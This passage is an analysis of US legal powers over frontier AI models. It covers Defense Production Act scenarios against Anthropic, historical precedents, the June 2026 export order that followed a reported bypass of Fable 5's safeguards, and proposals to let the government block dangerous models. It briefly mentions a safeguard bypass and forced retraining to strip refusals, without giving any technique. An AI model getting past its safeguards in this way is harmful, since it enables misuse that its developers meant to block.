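Congress then moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap budget law (section 2004 of the August bill text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House gave final approval on 1 September and the bill became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 2 December negotiators were still looking for a deal to replace the stopgap. Lawmakers expected another temporary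 measure lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). That measure could extend the DPA too. Unless Congress passes an extension, the powers in Title I and section 705 will lapse.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. This limit on Title I might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in force.

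If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would still have some power to compel companies. The act's 1990–91 lapse spanned the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on older laws, including the Selective Service Act of 1948. That law lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over plants that refuse. A developer could argue that a model running on its own computers is a service, which the 1948 law does not mention.

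### The threat of February 2026

Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials told Amodei on 24 February that they could invoke the DPA and use Anthropic's software without the company's agreement. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said this use of the law would be unprecedented. When the deadline passed three days later, Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk designation instead of a DPA order.

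The Pentagon never publicly explained what such an order would have required. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) infers that Hegseth meant Title I, which would have been far more coercive than Biden's reporting rules. He argues that an order's legality depends on what it requires. The mildest version would require only faster delivery, a stronger one would remove the developer's usage policy, and the most intrusive would make the developer retrain the model.

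### The same model, delivered first

Suppose a developer's computers are running at capacity and the Pentagon wants its requests answered before those of banks and hospitals. The government would have a strong case, because Title I covers services, agencies already use priority ratings to buy software, and the Pentagon would be asking for the same product as everyone else. The developer could mainly dispute the timing. Under Commerce's rules, a supplier that cannot meet the requested date must offer the earliest date it can.

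Neither of the likely constitutional objections would help the developer much. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people express things they do not believe, but this order would not change anything the model produces. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and the developer would receive its normal price. Customers who lost their place in the queue would probably get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a valuable contract when the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the First World War.

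A priority order would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

### The same model without the usage policy

The second order would cancel the developer's contractual limits on uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, without changing the model's weights. The government would argue that the product is the same because its weights and abilities are the same, and that only the terms differ. The government's best authority is the allocation power, because Congress expressly let the president set conditions. The priority power is less useful because Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise.

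Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. On that view, the government would be ordering a new product, and the act does not clearly require a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court whose research Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies think the act does require this. Baker himself thinks Congress would have to say so explicitly.

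Anthropic's conduct weakens its answer somewhat, because the company had already written a special addendum for government customers and offered to drop all but two of its limits. Limits that a company will adjust for one customer look more like terms of sale than features of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but he also cites Charlie Bullock, the 2024 study's first author, who observed that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

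The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) against a free speech claim. Some law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and wanted to keep its recruiters off campus. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress could require the schools to admit the recruiters, because hosting a recruiter does not express agreement with the military. Selling the military a model on its terms arguably does not express agreement either. A property claim would also be difficult if the developer kept the weights and received payment, although the two sides might disagree about a fair price.

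The government could win all these arguments and still not get what it wanted. Training builds some refusals into the weights, so Claude might decline a task that the contract no longer prohibited.

### A model retrained to drop its safeguards

To remove those refusals, the government would have to order the developer to train a different version. Rozenshtein identifies a textual argument for such an order. The DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and the government could describe retraining as such development. It could add that Anthropic is able to do the work because it has already trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial versions.

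The developer would have a stronger objection to this demand than to the second, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Commerce's rules let companies reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Bullock and colleagues point out that this exception comes from the department's regulations, not the act, so a president might override it by executive order.

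A court would then have to decide what the act permits. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The act plainly authorises some compulsion, which helps the government, but no provision mentions making a company remove safety features from its product. Title I also exempts contracts of employment. The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not use that title to stop the engineers from resigning.

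The free-speech argument is strongest here. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to shape the model's responses. Özden argues that this process necessarily expresses values, so an order to train a model that would carry out mass surveillance would compel the company to express values it rejects.

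The government has two plausible answers. Both sides in *303 Creative* agreed before trial that the designer's websites were expressive, but the government would not concede this about a model's weights, which are billions of numbers in a file. It could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* to argue that an analyst who reads Claude's answer on a classified network does not take it for Anthropic's opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to decisions made by algorithms.

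The developer might also claim that the order takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing it. Lawfare reports that xAI made a similar argument against a California law requiring developers to describe their training data. The developer's claim would be weaker if the order left the retrained weights with the developer than if it sent them to the Pentagon. But the Fifth Amendment guarantees only payment and gives no right to refuse, so it offers little help to a developer that objects to the use of its model.

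### The steel mills, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers but answered to Sawyer. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers struck for 53 days.

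Truman had based the seizure on his general powers as president. The DPA then included a procedure for requisitioning property, but his lawyers called it too slow. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has guided courts ever since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The seizure fell into the weakest category, partly because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

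A president who used Title I against a developer would have a much stronger case than Truman did, because a statute would support the order. *Youngstown* becomes a bigger problem for the government as its demand moves further from what the statute covers. Jones Walker, an American law firm, thinks that an order to remove a model's safeguards would raise questions under *Youngstown*. An order to surrender the weights might be even harder to defend, because Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, and a developer could argue that Congress deliberately withheld that power from later presidents.

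### The Clipper chip, 1993

The Clipper chip is a precedent for building government access into a product. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to protect phone calls from eavesdroppers while letting the police listen with legal authority. The NSA designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in half and store with two agencies. Investigators with a lawful wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

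No law required companies to use Clipper. The government bought phones containing it and hoped that large government demand would make it standard. Export controls also discouraged companies from selling strong encryption of their own. Privacy groups and much of the industry opposed the plan.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested the system on an early encryption card. With every message, the chip sent a data field that investigators needed to find the right key. The receiving chip checked that the field was genuine, but the check was only 16 bits long, which gives 65,536 possible values. Blaze's program tried random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then send a field that was useless to the police, and the strong encryption would still protect the call from eavesdroppers. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government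 had abandoned the scheme by 1996.

Clipper resembles a demand for a specially trained government model more than a demand for weights. The NSA had some of the world's best cryptographers, but an outsider found the mistake in Clipper soon after he could examine a working version. A developer making secret changes to a model for one customer would lose much of that outside scrutiny, and a model's weights are harder to inspect than a chip.

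### Yahoo's secret case, 2007–2008

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let intelligence officials order American companies to help them collect the communications of people believed to be abroad. Officials did not need a warrant for each target. Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, received such orders and refused to comply because it believed they violated the Fourth Amendment.

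The dispute went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests for intelligence surveillance in secret. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, but under its terms existing orders remained in force, and in April the court ordered Yahoo to comply. The government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 for each day that Yahoo refused. Yahoo complied in May while its appeal was pending, and lost the appeal in August. A censored version of the judgment appeared in January 2009 without the company's name, and the public did not learn of the threatened fine until the court released more papers in 2014.

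Of the four cases, Yahoo's is closest to that of a developer running a model on its own machines for the government, because in both, officials want continuing help from an existing service. But Congress had specifically authorised the orders to Yahoo, and the company was defending its customers' privacy, not its own right to decide what its product does. The case also shows that a developer could fight or obey an order without the public knowing. Unlike the law used against Yahoo, the DPA does not itself make such disputes secret, but an order about classified work would probably contain facts that the developer could not disclose.

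### Apple and the locked iPhone, 2016

After a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used. Agents could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this feature and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

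Apple refused. It estimated that the job would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, and argued that the 1789 act did not authorize such an order. It also argued that forcing it to write code against its beliefs would violate the First Amendment. In a similar case in New York, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, ruled for Apple on 29 February, finding that the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The day before the California hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. The government got into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled.

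Apple's case is the closest precedent for forced retraining, since the FBI wanted the company to build a weaker version of its own product. It is only a partial guide to a DPA order, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts enforce powers they already have. The DPA directly authorises compulsion, so the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI did.

The government also said in a footnote to one of its briefs that if Apple preferred not to write the software, it could hand over the phone's source code and the electronic signature that makes an iPhone accept new software, and the FBI would do the work. Similarly, if a developer refused to retrain a model, an administration could ask for the weights and do the fine-tuning itself. That would spare the developer's engineers the work and weaken the argument about compelled speech, but it would require a far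 larger handover.

### Why patent law does not reach the weights

American law already lets the government use patented inventions without the owner's permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction to stop the government or its contractors from using the invention. In the early 1960s the Pentagon relied on this law to buy cheap copies of the antibiotic tetracycline from abroad.

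Section 1498 works because patents are public. The inventor describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and in return gets the right to exclude others for a limited time. A government that wants a patented drug can read the patent and pay another factory to make it. Developers keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and no published description lets another company reproduce those exact weights. The law requires the government to pay for using an invention but gives it no power to demand secret weights.

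Part of section 1498 covers copyright in the same way. Whether weights qualify for copyright is unsettled, because American law generally protects works with a human author and a computer calculates the weights. Even if they do qualify, the government would need a copy of the weights before it could infringe the copyright. If it already had one, section 1498 could prevent the developer from using its patents to stop the government from running the model. The developer might still sue for breach of contract or the taking of a trade secret.

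### China's duty to assist the intelligence services

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police and state security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations.

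People disagree about how far these duties go in practice. The Chinese government points to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights, and Huawei published legal opinions arguing that the law could not force it to plant backdoors in its equipment. Critics reply that a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge a request. An American developer could take a DPA order to a judge and publicise the case, as Apple did. A Chinese company that did the same with an intelligence request could break the duty of secrecy.

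There is much better evidence that China forces companies to let officials test their models than that it forces them to supply models to its intelligence services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical support. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials had tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba by asking the models large numbers of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects.

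Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official also said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the armed forces and their suppliers. DeepSeek did not respond. The official had an interest in portraying the company as a threat, and the accusation was of voluntary cooperation rather than compliance with an order. There is no public record of an agency using Article 7 to take an AI model from a developer.

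Chinese agencies may rarely need to compel access, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their leading models, and an army unit can download them like anyone else. The duty to assist would matter more for what these companies keep private, such as unreleased models and records of what foreign customers typed.

### The threat as leverage

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change a developer's behaviour. He quotes Baker on the DPA: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result".

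The government has successfully used the threat of compulsion before. In October 2001, after anthrax letters killed several Americans, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, wanted to stockpile the antibiotic Cipro. He suggested that the government could override the patent held by Bayer, a German company, and buy copies elsewhere. Bayer cut the government's price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. The law was fairly clear, other factories could make the drug, and Bayer disagreed with Thompson only about price.

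None of this was true of Anthropic, which publicly refused two days after the threat. The company objected to particular uses of Claude, so money could not resolve the disagreement. The Pentagon had no other source for the same model, and it had undermined its own case by calling the company a possible security risk while treating its product as essential. The threat also met political opposition from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

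The threat's effect on other developers is harder to measure. The threat cannot explain xAI's deal, since xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. OpenAI signed on the 27th, while the threat was still pending, but it had other possible reasons to sign, since it stood to gain a valuable customer and kept control of its filters.

Officials have reason not to carry out the threat. An untested power continues to frighten developers, but they would all know if a court ruled that Title I does not cover a model's terms or training. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that President Trump was still citing the DPA in September 2026 as proof that the government could already rein in AI.

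A formal order might also work where a threat had failed. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would therefore comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days. The judge could restore a usage policy or a place in the queue that quickly. If the developer had already delivered weights without safeguards, the judge could order the Pentagon to delete them, but the developer could not check that the Pentagon had destroyed every copy.

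## Government control over release and over who may use a model

When a government controls release, the developer keeps the model, but officials decide whether and when it goes on sale and who may use it. Arms makers and chip exporters have long worked under such controls. In June 2026 the US government applied them to two AI models that were already on the market.

### Anthropic's own restriction in April

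In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. It committed $100 million to this programme, Project Glasswing. OpenAI similarly released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for disinformation, as RUSI notes.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* welcomes Anthropic's decision but objects that it was left to the company, because no American official had clear authority to stop a wide release and the next developer might choose differently. The article also mentions reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks. A government's list of approved users would carry the same risk.

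### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it.

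Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and had 90 minutes to comply. The order barred every foreign national from using both models, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese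 model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. The government published neither the order nor its evidence at the time. Officials may have had good reason to act before they were certain about a flaw in the most capable hacking model on sale, but they had less reason to withhold the details from Anthropic, the only company that could fix it.

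### The law behind the order

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on dual-use exports. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has regularly sent such notices to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese buyers whose work might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic order covered every foreigner, which was unprecedented.

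According to RUSI, the letter to Anthropic also referred to "emerging and foundational technologies". That phrase comes from a different section of the same act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a company, before Commerce writes a public rule. That section would be a more suitable legal basis for controlling a commercial AI model than a provision about weapons programmes.

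Export law applies inside the US because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, which is how the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Ordinary users of Fable 5 less clearly received an export, since the weights stayed on the company's machines. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using a computing service remotely is not generally an export in itself. The government could answer that a model's replies may contain controlled technology, such as a working method of attack.

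Commerce lifted the order before any court ruled on these questions. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, so a developer that sued would start at a disadvantage, though it could still bring constitutional claims.

### How the models returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet a few organisations but not the general public.

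On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, including through deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In the letter, which Reuters saw and DW described, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks.

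Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained with the government's help. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic offered officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, engineers to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the government had more testing access after the 18-day dispute about release than before it.

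### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20 and describes them as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them.

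OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder words, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share a list without seeking approval, so the two accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI also wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It had judged the model below its own critical threshold for hacking, though it acknowledged that tests cannot anticipate every use.

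The general release began on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved it, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the process "very productive".

### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. One of the sources said that future partners would need explicit government approval. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through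 which government and industry find and fix software flaws. A source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of access.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally accurate, because Executive Order 14409 makes its review voluntary, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of what happened in practice. The company wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations "following the US government's approval", and that it was coordinating with officials about the remaining Glasswing partners. The June order barred only foreign nationals, so these organisations may have needed permission because many of them employ foreigners. Even so, the government was in effect deciding which American companies could use a US company's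 model.

The framework completed in August did little to explain how officials choose who gets access. Axios reports that it requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the government's review, but doesn't make clear who qualifies as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

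A bank on the list can search its systems with a new model weeks before criminals can buy something similar, which gives it more time than a bank left off. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, with no published rules, the administration could also give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

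Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Foreign governments have even less recourse. After the June order, RUSI warned that allies now knew they could lose a frontier model overnight and would look harder for alternatives. In Britain, a group of companies including the arms maker BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

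### Encryption as a munition

American governments treated strong encryption as a weapon for most of the Cold War and some years after it. Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Officials mostly allowed exports of weak versions. Netscape, for example, made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for foreigners. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using computers at his institute and two universities.

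In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

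Bernstein won in the trial court. In 1996 the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and he won again under the new rules. A federal appeals court upheld his victory two to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or prompt review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but in January 2000 Commerce relaxed its rules so that people could publish encryption source code after notifying the government. The rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003, leaving no binding precedent.

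By then the controls were failing for commercial reasons too. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US, and American companies complained that the rules were sending customers to foreign competitors. The rules also had a large loophole because they exempted printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the published source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software without breaking American law.

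### Satellite pictures and the purchase of 2001

Since 1992, private American companies have needed a Commerce Department licence to operate satellites that photograph the Earth. The licences have let the government order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of an area when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control.

When the US began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, an American company, Space Imaging, was selling pictures sharp enough to show objects a metre across. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the company's pictures of Afghanistan, and the government did not use shutter control. The agency paid about $1.9 million for the first month, renewed the deal once and let it lapse in December. The company could then sell the pictures to anyone.

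The purchase avoided a lawsuit that the government might have lost, since news organisations had long argued that shutter control violated the First Amendment. It also gave Space Imaging a reason to cooperate. The purchase was cheap because the agency needed pictures of only one country for two months, and Space Imaging was then the only company selling images of that quality.

Foreign competition later weakened another limit on satellite pictures. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources, which in practice meant a limit of two metres. Foreign companies began selling much sharper images, and in 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to sell images as detailed as 40 centimetres. That year it also rewrote its licensing rules so that a satellite faces only minimal conditions if its pictures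 are substantially the same as those available from foreign companies.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government control over inventions it does not own. Patent Office staff show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it as often as they think necessary. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

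According to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, 6,057 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2022. The total had risen slowly for several years. Most of the orders cover work that the government paid for. Private inventors typically receive at most a few dozen new orders a year.

An inventor can appeal a secrecy order to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, first from the agency and then in court. Public protest has sometimes brought faster results. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had designed. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

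Patent secrecy orders have lasted partly because inventors must apply to the government for a patent, so officials see the invention before the public does. A company that keeps its invention as a trade secret, as AI developers do with their model weights, does not go through this review. A secrecy order also cannot stop a foreign laboratory from making the same discovery.

### Why some controls held

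The government controlled Afghan imagery and secret patents while each was held by a single source that had not yet released it. It lost control of encryption software, which programmers in dozens of countries could write for themselves.

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than encryption software was. Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from its users in an evening because none of them held the weights. But when the government suppresses one model, other developers can still build models with the same abilities, and they were close behind. On 17 July, just over five weeks after Fable 5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, responded that "this is how you lose the AI race".

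Closed models can have a larger lead at particular tasks than they do on average, and RUSI judged in June that they still led at the hardest parts of exploiting software flaws. A delay of a few weeks may also be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their systems. A long restriction is much harder to justify when foreigners can download equivalent models. The August framework does not address this problem because it excludes models with published weights.

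*Bernstein* suggests that American judges will question a system that gives officials wide discretion and no deadline. But Bernstein himself waited more than four years for an appeal ruling, and the June order lasted only 18 days. A developer's product may lose its lead in two months, so court review is useful only if a judge can act within days. A developer might also find it harder than Bernstein did to win a free-speech claim. The appeals court protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and they cannot read weights that way.

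Buying exclusive access would avoid most of these legal problems, but it would cost far more than the satellite deal did. The mapping agency paid less than $2 million a month to be one satellite company's only customer for images of one country. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5. To be the only customer, the government would have to match the revenue from all of them, and do the same for each competitor with a similar model. It might be able to afford a short head start for cyber defenders. An export order is a tempting substitute because it requires no payment to the developer.

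### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The American order of June cut off this kind of remote use.

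The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

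China's rules matter to the US government because Chinese models are the main foreign alternatives that weaken American controls. If China applied its licensing strictly to new open models, fewer foreign users could replace a suspended American model with a Chinese one. The exemptions suggest that China does not intend to be that strict, at least for now.

### Proposals for a formal power to block a model

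In an essay of 10 June, two days before the government withdrew Anthropic's models, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks, as Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports. Anthropic repeated the point while complying with the June order. It wanted the power set out in statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

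Anthropic (2026) detailed the proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. The rules would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could act if the developer had skipped the required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

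The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for these remedies and might not be allowed to rely on its own view of the risk. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic presents all of these as options, so how much power the agency has would depend on which ones Congress picks.

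Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal that also relied on an outside evaluator. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators,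 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge to block the model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework, but the bill is narrower. It drops automated AI research from the list of dangers that can justify a block, and it requires the risk to be imminent. The framework would also have let the agency act against a developer that avoided a proper evaluation, before anyone had proved that its model was dangerous. This matters because a developer that tests badly may produce no evidence of imminent harm.

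Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. He argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism, but these concerned the wording that would override state laws.

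Two other proposals give officials more freedom. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes letting a regulator, possibly the Federal Trade Commission, test a model when its developer wants to release it widely, and pause the release if the model crosses a preset harm threshold. The Center for American Progress suggests Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

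| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | The commerce secretary | A reported way around safeguards; no written details for the developer | No ordinary court review; constitutional claims only |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | Risk reports and independent evaluations | A court hearing before the remedy, or fast review after it |
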